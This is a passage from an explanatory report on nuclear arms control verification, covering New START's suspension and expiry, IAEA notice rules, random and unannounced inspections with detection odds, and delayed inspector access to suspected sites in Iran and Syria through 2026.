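Officials from both sides were due to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November 2022. Two weeks earlier, in the podcast *New New START or New Finish?*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how anyone could carry out inspections during a conventional war. Russia called off the meeting shortly before it was to start.

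On February 21, 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and argued that any future limits should also count British and French nuclear weapons. Another reason was his objection to inspections. Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russian nuclear bombers, in December 2022, and Putin said that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack such bases. He considered it absurd for the same countries to ask to inspect them.

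The United States argued that the war did not release Russia from its obligations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty let either side withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia had not withdrawn, and the State Department called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In June 2023 the United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own notifications about missile movements and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

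The two explanations are hard to separate from the war. Both sides could probably have settled Russia's complaint about travel with special flights and visas if they had wanted to. The complaint about Engels was more fundamental, because Russia was treating the inspectors as agents of an enemy, much as Soviet leaders had done before the 1980s.

Verification had suffered even before the suspension. In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept its deployed warheads within the limit of 1,550 throughout 2022, although it did not believe that Russia had gone far over. Satellites could still reveal new silos or submarines, but not a few extra warheads under the nose cones of existing missiles, which the random checks had been meant to detect.

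### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. The offer did not include a return of inspectors. Washington did not take it up because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian business daily Kommersant. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave a harsher explanation in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), telling the Russian state news agency Sputnik that the United States wanted to be free to use its "breakaway" nuclear capability, apparently meaning stored warheads that it could put back on its missiles.

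New START expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Six months later, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because negotiating a replacement would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

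The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention inspections. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

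President Donald Trump was asked around the time of the summit whether he would propose inspections in the United States, China and Russia, and said he thought that would be fine, according to Kolinichenko's *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России* (2026), a report for the Russian news site Vesti. China had long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia made deep cuts. President Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in his statement before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but the summit produced no steps towards limits that inspectors could check. As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia had not agreed to any new inspections of each other's nuclear forces.

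## Unannounced and random inspections by the IAEA

IAEA inspectors return to the same nuclear plants year after year, and their usual notice names the plant, whereas New START inspectors could keep Russia from knowing in advance which base they would visit. Any surprise in an IAEA inspection therefore has to come from its timing or from what inspectors ask to see once they are inside.

### The notice rules

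The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreements follow a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Paragraph 83 of the model sets the minimum notice for inspections.

| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a large plant or sealed store with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
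| Routine inspection anywhere else, including power reactors | One week |
| Check on material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Check on a country's first declaration or a plant's design | One week |
| Special inspection, when other information is inadequate | As soon as possible after talks with the country |

The notice for a routine inspection must give the inspectors' names, the plant, the area they will visit and the dates. The operator of a power reactor gets a week's notice, whereas a country hosting an inspection under the INF Treaty had nine hours' warning of which base had been chosen.

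A week's notice does little harm if inspectors are coming to count declared material. An operator that has secretly sent away 50 kilograms of plutonium cannot replace it in a week unless another plant lends it some. Notice helps an operator that is misusing its equipment much more, because the operator can stop and put everything back.

Paragraph 84 has from the start allowed the IAEA to carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. But the IAEA must take the plant's operating schedule into account and try to minimise practical difficulties for the operator. Whenever practicable, it must also tell the country the general periods when it can expect inspections, including unannounced ones.

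The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, gives inspectors access to more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 countries. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, but those already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They must make the request in writing and explain why they want access and what they will do. Visits take place in working hours unless the country agrees otherwise.

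Two-hour access extends late site designation to individual buildings, which inspectors can name after they arrive at a site. Suppose inspectors give a week's notice of a visit to a research reactor on a site with 30 buildings. On the second morning they ask to see a workshop 400 metres away. The operator has had a week's notice of the inspection but only two hours' notice for the workshop. It can burn papers in two hours, but it probably cannot remove traces of plutonium from the floor. To be safe, it would have to clean all 30 buildings before every announced inspection.

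### Why unannounced visits were rare

For decades, the IAEA rarely used its power to inspect without notice, probably because its inspection goals didn't require surprise. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, explains that the agency set a time limit for detecting the loss of each kind of material, based roughly on how long a country would need to turn it into bomb parts. The limits were one month for unused fuel containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

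The three-month limit meant four visits a year to each reactor, whether or not the inspectors announced them. Seals and cameras monitored the reactors between visits. Unannounced visits would have cost more without helping the agency meet its goal any sooner.

Unannounced inspections are also inconvenient for the host country, which has the right to send escorts with the inspectors and so must either keep staff on call or let the inspectors start without them. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) acknowledges that countries may find this challenging but says that the agency can still come unannounced.

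As the IAEA moved away from a fixed calendar and scheduled fewer inspections, it had more reason to make the remaining ones random and unpredictable. From 2002, it could reduce inspections of some power reactors from four a year to one if it was satisfied that the country had no secret plant for extracting plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

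### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants were an early exception. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, piped together in groups called cascades. If the operator reconnects the cascades so that each feeds the next, the same centrifuges can make weapons-grade uranium, which contains more than 90 percent uranium-235.

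Inspectors therefore needed to see the pipes, but the owners wanted to keep them out because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and would help other countries build bombs. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with the technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Under "limited frequency unannounced access", inspectors enter the centrifuge hall only occasionally, but the operator does not know in advance when they will come.

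The IAEA picks the date of an unannounced inspection at a gas centrifuge enrichment plant without telling the operator. When inspectors ask to enter the centrifuge hall, the operator has two hours to let them in. It can cover sensitive equipment in that time and then lead the inspectors along an agreed route. They look for new pipes and for undeclared places where someone could feed uranium in or draw it off. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a 2016 Princeton study by Goldston, Walker and Glaser, reports that inspectors compare what they see with photographs of the approved layout. They may also measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces with cotton to collect uranium particles.

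Whether two hours' notice is short enough depends on how the operator changed the plant. The operator would probably need days to undo changes made by cutting and rejoining pipes, but could close a valve in minutes. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* warns designers that a flexible layout may help the operator but makes the plant harder to inspect.

On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors inspected Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built inside a mountain, without notice. They found that Iran had connected two cascades producing uranium enriched to 60 percent in a way substantially different from what it had declared two months earlier. Iran should have told the agency about the change beforehand. Iranian officials said an inspector had made a mistake.

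The next day, inspectors took samples at the plant that turned out to contain particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations during production. The IAEA later found its information consistent with that explanation and said it had no further questions about the particles at that stage.

Inspectors found an undeclared change during the unannounced visit to Fordow, but the finding did not show that Iran was trying to make weapons-grade uranium. An announced inspection might have missed the change. One cascade had modified pipes that made it easier to switch between enrichment levels, so Iran might have been able to restore the declared arrangement within the usual 24 hours' notice. Inspectors could visit Fordow often at the time, but they lost that access after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

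### Mailbox declarations and random inspections at fuel plants

Fuel plants receive low-enriched uranium in steel cylinders, press it into pellets and ship it out as finished fuel. An inspector who comes on a fixed date can count what is there, but not the cylinders and fuel that have come and gone since the last visit. The IAEA cannot afford to keep an inspector at every plant.

The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections to draw conclusions about all the material passing through a plant from the part its inspectors measure. The operator keeps newly arrived or finished items on site for an agreed time, and inspectors arrive at random to measure the items being held. Every item therefore has some chance of being inspected, which allows the inspectors to generalize from their measurements.

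For this to work, the operator has to say what each item contains before it learns whether anyone will check. It does so with a mailbox declaration, an entry that it sends to the IAEA or types into an IAEA computer at the plant and cannot change afterwards. Enrichment plants use the same system for the cylinders they fill:

1. The operator fills a cylinder and disconnects it.
2. Within about a day, it enters the cylinder's identification number, weight, enrichment and production date in the mailbox.
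3. It moves the cylinder to a holding area and keeps it there for the agreed time.
4. Inspectors arrive on a randomly chosen day, read the mailbox and check that every cylinder on the list is there.
5. They weigh some of the cylinders and measure their enrichment.
6. When the holding time ends, the operator can ship the cylinder, whether or not anyone has inspected it.

Suppose an operator fills a cylinder with 1,500 kilograms of uranium, secretly removes 300 and records the remaining 1,200 as the full amount. If it could wait for inspectors to arrive before making the entry, it would leave the cylinder intact and record 1,500 when they came, and cheat when they didn't. If it could edit the entry, it would do the same by correcting the record when inspectors arrived. With a permanent entry, the operator has to choose between a true record and a false one while an inspection is still possible.

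Under New START, too, a base had to list the warheads on every missile before the inspectors picked one. But a missile stays at the base for months. A cylinder may leave within days, so without the holding time the operator could ship it before anyone could compare it with the record.

The operator cannot change a record once it is in the mailbox, but it can still change the stock. If the operator in the example had recorded 1,500 kilograms but kept only 1,200 in the cylinder, advance warning would give it time to return the missing uranium or borrow some from another plant. IAEA inspectors therefore also check for borrowed material.

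### The odds of a random visit

Suppose inspectors have a chance *p* of visiting a plant in any given week, and a diversion of nuclear material stays visible for *k* weeks. If a visit in one week doesn't affect the chance of a visit in the next, the formula for repeated New START checks applies, with weeks in place of visits:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance of a visit each week | Average visits a year | Visible for 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 weeks |
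|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 5% | 19% | 46% | 74% |
| 10% | 5.2 | 10% | 34% | 72% | 94% |
| 25% | 13 | 25% | 68% | 97% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise the diversion whenever they visit.

Random visits are most useful against cheating that the operator can hide quickly. If inspectors come on the first of every month, an operator that needs three weeks for a secret production run can start on the second and clean up before the month ends, and the inspectors will never catch it. If the same 12 visits a year fall at random, the chance of a visit in any week is 23 percent and the chance of catching a three-week run is 54 percent. An operator that tries three separate runs has a 91 percent chance of being caught at least once.

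Fixed visits work better than random ones when the evidence cannot be hidden. If a fuel rod assembly is permanently removed, inspectors who count every three months are sure to notice within three months. Random visits would have to average more than eight a year to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of noticing as quickly. The IAEA therefore has good reason to combine random visits with a scheduled annual count.

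The agency plans around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A standard cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, which at 5 percent enrichment includes about 77 kilograms of uranium-235. One cylinder therefore holds a significant quantity, although a country would still have to enrich the uranium further in another plant to make a bomb.

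If the operator must hold each cylinder for seven days and inspectors make six random visits a year, the chance of a visit on any given day is 1.6 percent, and the chance of catching one falsely recorded cylinder is only 11 percent. Holding cylinders for 14 days raises the chance of detection to 21 percent but doubles the number the operator must keep on hand. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the IAEA aims for detection probabilities between 20 and 90 percent, depending on the material.

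An operator that needs to divert more material runs a greater risk of being caught. If it falsified ten cylinders in ten different weeks, with a seven-day holding time, inspectors would have a 69 percent chance of catching at least one. The operator could lower this risk by falsifying all ten in the same week, but a sudden loss that large would be harder to hide from the annual count and from the customers expecting the fuel.

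### How a host can see inspectors coming

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describes IAEA inspections in its slides as "hardly 'surprising'", citing the notice periods and the host's right to send escorts. A host can learn of an inspection in advance even without formal notice.

If inspectors needed a new visa for each trip, the host would learn from the application that they were coming. The Additional Protocol requires countries to provide a visa within a month of a request and make it valid for at least a year, with multiple entries where needed. The host still knows who the inspectors are, because the IAEA proposes them to the host, which can reject any of them.

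Rosenthal and colleagues point out that airlines may send a passenger list to the destination country before an inspector arrives. Border officials and plant guards can then delay the inspector. If the flight takes five hours, the drive three and access to the centrifuge hall two, an operator that learns of the trip at take-off has ten hours' warning of an unannounced inspection. In that time it can close valves and remove a temporary hose, but it probably cannot rebuild the pipes between cascades.

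The passenger list does not show which plant the inspector will visit. Operators in a country with 20 plants still have to guess, as hosts under the INF Treaty did when a team landed in Moscow, but if the country has only one plant, the list gives its operator as much warning as a formal notice would.

The IAEA can shorten the notice period by stationing inspectors nearby. It has field offices in Canada and Japan, and its inspectors can travel freely through much of Europe. At a group of plutonium plants in Japan, resident inspectors can carry out random checks with about two hours' notice.

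Escorts can delay inspectors after they arrive. The model agreement forbids this, but a guard acting in good faith may still keep a team waiting because he cannot find the right official.

A predictable schedule can reveal when inspections will happen even if nobody leaks the dates. If inspectors make exactly one random visit each quarter, an operator visited on 10 January knows that no other visit will come before April. The model agreement creates the same problem at small plants, where it allows no more than one routine inspection a year. For the odds in the table above to hold, a visit this week must not make another next week less likely. Inspectors would sometimes have to return the next day, which is expensive and annoys honest operators.

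### Plants that could outrun the inspectors

Random visits also have to come soon enough to stop a country from making a bomb. Goldston and colleagues calculated how quickly the operator of a large centrifuge plant could make weapons-grade uranium. Their example plant could fuel about 30 large reactors and had eight units, each with ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges.

In their scenario, the operator rearranges one unit and leaves the other seven making 5 percent enriched uranium. Nine cascades in the rearranged unit enrich this uranium to about 34 percent, and the tenth enriches it to 94 percent. With ten days' worth of stored 5 percent uranium, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium (each containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235) a month, or about one every two days. Without the stored uranium, it could still make 12 a month.

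These figures exclude the time needed to rearrange the pipes and get the cascades running steadily, which the researchers thought might take days. The researchers also assumed that the operator would set aside partly enriched leftovers instead of recycling them, which is wasteful but simpler. They treated the figures as a rough guide, but the figures would have to be wrong by a large factor for monthly inspections to give reliable warning.

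An operator might take a week to rearrange the plant and then run it for three days, long enough to make more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have a 15 percent chance of arriving during those ten days if they made six random visits a year, and a 28 percent chance if they made twelve. The official detection limit for low-enriched uranium is still a year, but Rosenthal and colleagues note that it dates from when enrichment plants were slower and would be much shorter if the IAEA set it today.

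The Princeton researchers propose using instruments to monitor the plant between visits. An instrument at the plant needs no notice period, just as the American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory needed none. Monitors on the main pipes would measure enrichment, and scales would track the weight of the cylinders. If the operator diverted a unit to secret production, its normal flow would stop and the readings would change.

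The operator could explain the change by saying the unit was closed for maintenance. If this happened often, inspectors could not visit every time to check. The researchers therefore suggest several ways to detect the rearrangement itself. Seals could show that someone had opened a connection point, and gas detectors could pick up the hydrogen fluoride that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks from a cut pipe. Cameras could compare the pipes with an approved layout without sending pictures outside, and a robot could patrol the halls for hidden cylinders.

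To protect the plant's secrets, each instrument might send only two signals every six hours, one showing whether it was working and the other whether a person should check the plant. False alarms could be a problem. The example plant would need 24 enrichment monitors, which would send about 35,000 reports a year. If one in 10,000 were a false alarm, inspectors would receive three or four a year from those monitors alone. The researchers want alarms to trigger visits only very rarely, preferably after several independent instruments have detected something wrong.

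Operators might accept the equipment because it could let them ship cylinders without waiting for an inspector. But the IAEA has to negotiate the right to send data out of each plant, and some of the proposed scales would belong to the operator, who might tamper with them. An alarm would only give the IAEA a reason to send inspectors to the centrifuge hall. If the operator refused to let them in, the IAEA's director general could call a board meeting within hours.

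## Delayed access to suspected nuclear sites in Iran and Syria

IAEA inspectors can enter a declared centrifuge hall two hours after asking, but they have waited months or years to enter suspected sites that a country has never declared. The country knows exactly which place they want to see, so it can use the wait to clean up. Since 2003, Iran and Syria have altered or demolished several such sites before letting inspectors take samples, though the samples have often contained uranium anyway.

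### Five sites and what was left of them

| Site | When it came under suspicion | Sampling | Changes before sampling | What the samples showed | The state's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | By March 2003 | August 2003 | Workshop rebuilt inside | Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium | Imported centrifuge parts were contaminated |
| Lavizan-Shian, Tehran | June 2004 | June 2004 | Buildings razed, soil removed | No nuclear material | The city needed the land for a road |
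| Dair Alzour, Syria | September 2007, when Israel bombed it | June 2008 | Ruins cleared, new building put up | Processed natural uranium | Israeli missiles contained uranium |
| Parchin, near Tehran | Early 2012, when the IAEA asked to see one building | September 2015 | Nearby buildings demolished, soil removed, interior renovated | Two particles of apparently processed natural uranium | The building stored chemicals for explosives |
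| Turquzabad, Tehran | September 2018 | February 2019 | Containers removed, ground scraped | Several kinds of uranium, some of it enriched | Saboteurs contaminated the site |

Kalaye Electric was a workshop where Iran had assembled and tested centrifuges. Iran said it had never put uranium in them. Inspectors first visited in March 2003 but could not take samples, and CBS News reported in June that Iran had turned away a team that came to take them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran refused again in July and allowed sampling in August. By then the workshop looked considerably different. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage building into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned that the work might make its samples less accurate.

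The samples still contained enriched uranium, as the IAEA reported that November. In October, Iran had admitted feeding uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges at Kalaye. This also explained why inspectors had found 1.9 kilograms of the gas missing from two cylinders, a loss Iran had blamed on leaky valves and summer heat. The highly enriched particles were the most alarming, but the IAEA later judged that most of them had probably arrived on second-hand foreign parts, as Iran said.

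Inspectors reached Lavizan-Shian in June 2004, within weeks of the publication of satellite images showing that the site had been razed. Iran had razed it in late 2003 and early 2004, before anyone asked to visit, so even an unannounced inspection would have found bare ground. Soil and plant samples showed no nuclear material. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that Iran would not let inspectors see the rubble it had hauled away. Iran says that the city took over the land for an expressway and that Iran gave the IAEA the paperwork at the time.

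The IAEA later concluded from other information that people at Lavizan-Shian had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal and treated the flakes with chemicals. It nevertheless told Iran in January 2022 that the issue was "no longer outstanding". According to the IAEA's quarterly report for February 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, this was because Iran was providing too little information, the site had been levelled and too much time had passed. Albright and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not regard the matter as resolved. Inspectors remained suspicious, but the demolition had removed any realistic chance of a full account.

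Syria also cleaned up before the IAEA asked for access. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and built over them. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence that the building had been a reactor only in April 2008. The IAEA asked to visit in May, and inspectors arrived in June, nine months after the bombing. They found a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium. The IAEA thought it unlikely that these came from Israeli missiles, because their composition and shape did not match uranium munitions. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, but it relied on photographs and the layout of the site as well as the particles. Inspectors had to wait until 2024 to take samples at three other places thought to be connected with the building, and they found processed uranium at one.

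The IAEA had information that a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, had held a large steel chamber for testing explosives for nuclear weapons. After the IAEA asked in early 2012 to visit the building, satellite images showed water running out of it and crews demolishing nearby structures and removing soil. More than three and a half years later, the IAEA's director general entered the building and found an empty, recently renovated room. Iranian staff took swipe samples from the surfaces themselves while the IAEA monitored them.

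Two uranium particles were too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at Parchin. The IAEA said that its evidence did not support Iran's account of storing chemicals there, and that work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of delay helping the host, because most of the visible work took place between the IAEA's request for access and its visit.

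Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN in September 2018 that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad. The speech gave Iran clear warning that inspectors might want to visit the site. From early November, the IAEA watched by satellite as crews scraped and landscaped the ground. Inspectors took samples the following February and found several kinds of uranium. The IAEA concluded that shipping containers there had held nuclear material, or equipment heavily contaminated with it, and that some of the containers had been moved intact in 2018 to an unknown destination.

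Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) replied in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that Turquzabad was an area of ordinary warehouses for goods such as detergent, cloth and tyres. It said that a tenant had made minor changes to the land at the landlord's request, that workers had dismantled all the containers on the spot, and that Iranian security services had found signs of sabotage.

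### Why uranium particles survive cleaning

Cutting, grinding or chemically processing uranium produces dust, much of it too fine to see. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so a milligram of spilled oxide could form about 170 million such particles. If a crew removed 99.999 percent of the spill, about 1,700 particles would remain, and inspectors might need to find only a few.

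Uranium particles settle in cracks, drains and ventilation ducts, and cleaners can carry them into other rooms on their shoes and tools. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so a country cannot wait for the evidence to decay.

Laboratories can analyse individual particles from inspectors' cotton wipes. Each particle contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to compare the amounts of different isotopes. The result shows whether the uranium is natural, enriched or depleted (left over after enrichment). Some of the enriched particles from Turquzabad also contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors and is almost absent from nature. At least some of that material had therefore been through a reactor before enrichment.

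Demolishing a site does not guarantee concealment either. The IAEA believes that Iran processed uranium ore at Varamin, south of Tehran, between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors took samples in August 2020, 16 years later, and found particles consistent with uranium ore processing. Iran says the site was used to extract sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical. Inspectors found no trace of the chemical, but Iran says this does not prove it was never there.

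Lavizan-Shian shows the limits of environmental sampling. Removing a site's walls, floors and topsoil also removes most of the particles. Ordinary soil also contains a little natural uranium, so laboratories have to look for particles that are unusually pure or have shapes produced by industrial processing. This is harder than detecting enriched uranium, which would be unexpected at almost any site.

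Even a good sample cannot show who brought the uranium or how much there was. Innocent explanations are sometimes right. In 2003 inspectors found undeclared depleted uranium at two facilities in Tehran, and Iran suggested that some of it had come from imported shielded containers. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and agreed that this explanation was possible.

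Iran's claim of sabotage is harder to test. A saboteur with access to uranium could contaminate a warehouse, but at Turquzabad would have needed several kinds of uranium, and would also have had to contaminate Varamin, which Iran had largely demolished years earlier. In June 2023 Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to find the source of the particles. By May 2025 it was showing the IAEA what it called substantive traces of sabotage. Sabotage is possible but unlikely, and it does not account for the containers that, according to the IAEA, were removed intact.

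### Weapons work that leaves no uranium behind

Much of the work of designing a nuclear weapon requires no uranium. A team can simulate an explosion on a computer, develop detonators, or use another metal in place of uranium to test whether explosives will squeeze a core evenly. Engineers can also make centrifuge parts and spin centrifuges empty. If Iran's first account of Kalaye had been true, any uranium in the workshop would have come from contamination on imported parts.

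Such work leaves other evidence, including explosive residue, unusual tools and large test chambers. But a munitions factory has good reasons to have explosives, and a crew can move tools overnight. The IAEA concluded that Iran carried out explosive tests in 2003 at a site the agency calls Marivan, to prepare for using neutron detectors, which can show whether a weapon's trigger has worked. Inspectors found depleted uranium particles when they visited the site in 2020. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles, and the IAEA stopped pursuing the matter but did not change its view of the tests.

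Albright and colleagues report that inspectors could not enter a control bunker at Marivan during the 2020 visit, and that Iran later demolished it. Iran said the bunker had been used to defuse old munitions. Inspectors had little left to check, because the bunker was gone and there was no uranium that could settle the question.

### The 24-day procedure

The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, was meant to limit how long disputes over access could last. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access but set no deadline for settling a dispute if Iran refused a request.

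Under the deal, the IAEA first had to explain its concerns about an undeclared site and ask Iran to clarify. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, which started the 24-day period.

| Day | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IAEA asks for access and gives its reasons |
| By day 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access or another way to settle the concern |
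| By day 21 | If they cannot agree, a commission of the deal's eight parties decides what Iran must do |
| By day 24 | Iran carries out the decision |

A decision needed five of the eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. If Iran still refused, any of the other countries could start the process of restoring UN sanctions, which would take several more weeks.

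Critics in Washington argued that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, was most worried about small workshops, where a crew could lay new floors, repaint the walls and tear out the ventilation. Critics also pointed out that the request for clarification, which had no deadline of its own, came before the 24 days began, so Iran would know which site was in question well before then.

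The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and other defenders of the deal replied that nuclear material leaves traces that a crew cannot reliably remove in 24 days. They added that American satellites would be monitoring the site, and that sudden demolition would itself be incriminating.

Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different kinds of cheating. Iran would struggle to erase a hidden enrichment plant in a month, because the plant would need heavy equipment and would scatter uranium particles. But Iran could remove computers or a bench for testing detonators in one night. The argument about satellites is weaker than the one about particles. Satellite images showed the work at Parchin and Turquzabad but not what Iran had removed, and Iran had an innocent explanation each time.

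Critics usually compared the 24-day limit with "anywhere, anytime" inspections, which no country had accepted without first losing a war. The limit would have been an improvement on what happened in practice. Inspectors waited about five months after their first visit to sample Kalaye, and more than three and a half years for Parchin. Even access within 24 hours would have made no difference at Lavizan-Shian.

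The IAEA appears never to have used the procedure. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and inspectors visited Turquzabad the next year under the Additional Protocol. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit Varamin and Marivan, also under the protocol. Iran refused for about seven months and agreed only after the IAEA's board passed a resolution and its director general travelled to Tehran. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

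### How Iran got hold of IAEA documents

Iran also seems to have known what some inspectors were going to ask. In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed the agency's own highly confidential documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, which carries a Reuters story, quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying that the case dated back a few years. When a journalist asked whether the documents might have been Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed to the agency, Grossi said no.

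Albright and colleagues say the documents included questions the IAEA planned to ask in upcoming inspections. The agency did not explain how Iran obtained them.

A similar accusation had appeared three years earlier. In May 2022, The Wall Street Journal's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* described confidential IAEA papers that had circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006, some with handwritten notes in Persian. The newspaper reported that the officials used the papers to prepare cover stories and falsified a record. According to several of the Iranian documents, the papers had been obtained through "intelligence methods". Israeli agents had taken the files from an archive in Tehran in 2018.

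Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, published some of the files a few days later, as Al Arabiya's *Israel says Iran used stolen UN watchdog documents to evade nuclear probes* (2022) reported. Israel was trying to persuade other governments not to revive the 2015 deal, so it had a motive to make Iran look bad. Iran's foreign minister said that "the Zionists are spreading a lot of lies", according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Says Iran Stole Classified Docs From UN Atomic Agency*.

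The IAEA's 2025 finding is stronger evidence that Iran had IAEA documents, since the agency can recognise its own papers. But the agency has not published its evidence, and it is unclear whether the two accounts concern the same documents. The agency also has not publicly shown that the documents helped Iran hide anything at a particular site. Iran called the finding slander and demanded that the IAEA withdraw it.

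Knowing the IAEA's questions in advance would help Iran decide what to disclose, which extra time to clean up a site would not. Albright told the newspaper that Iran could disclose what the IAEA already knew or would probably discover, while hiding the rest more carefully. For example, a host that knows inspectors have a photograph of one building can prepare an explanation for it and not mention another. Inspectors might take the admission as a sign of honesty. Iraq's spying on UN inspectors in the 1990s focused more on where they would go next than on what they would ask.

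### Access since the June 2025 attacks

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, in late August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how other inspections would resume.

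On 10 and 11 September, the IAEA gave Iran 14 days' notice, far more than the rules required, of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. According to the IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran at first allowed the work at only one facility, a research reactor in Tehran. Iran let inspectors into more facilities over the following weeks, but said that its Supreme National Security Council had to approve any cooperation. On 20 November, the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

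By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities. They had been to every undamaged one except a power plant in early construction, which held no nuclear material. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also describes satellite images of regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the tunnels. Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack and that normal inspections were untenable.

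The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped. They resumed at Bushehr on 1 June, but the IAEA's report that month, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), said inspectors had visited no other site since the attacks. Grossi told the board in November that Bushehr was still the only site inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

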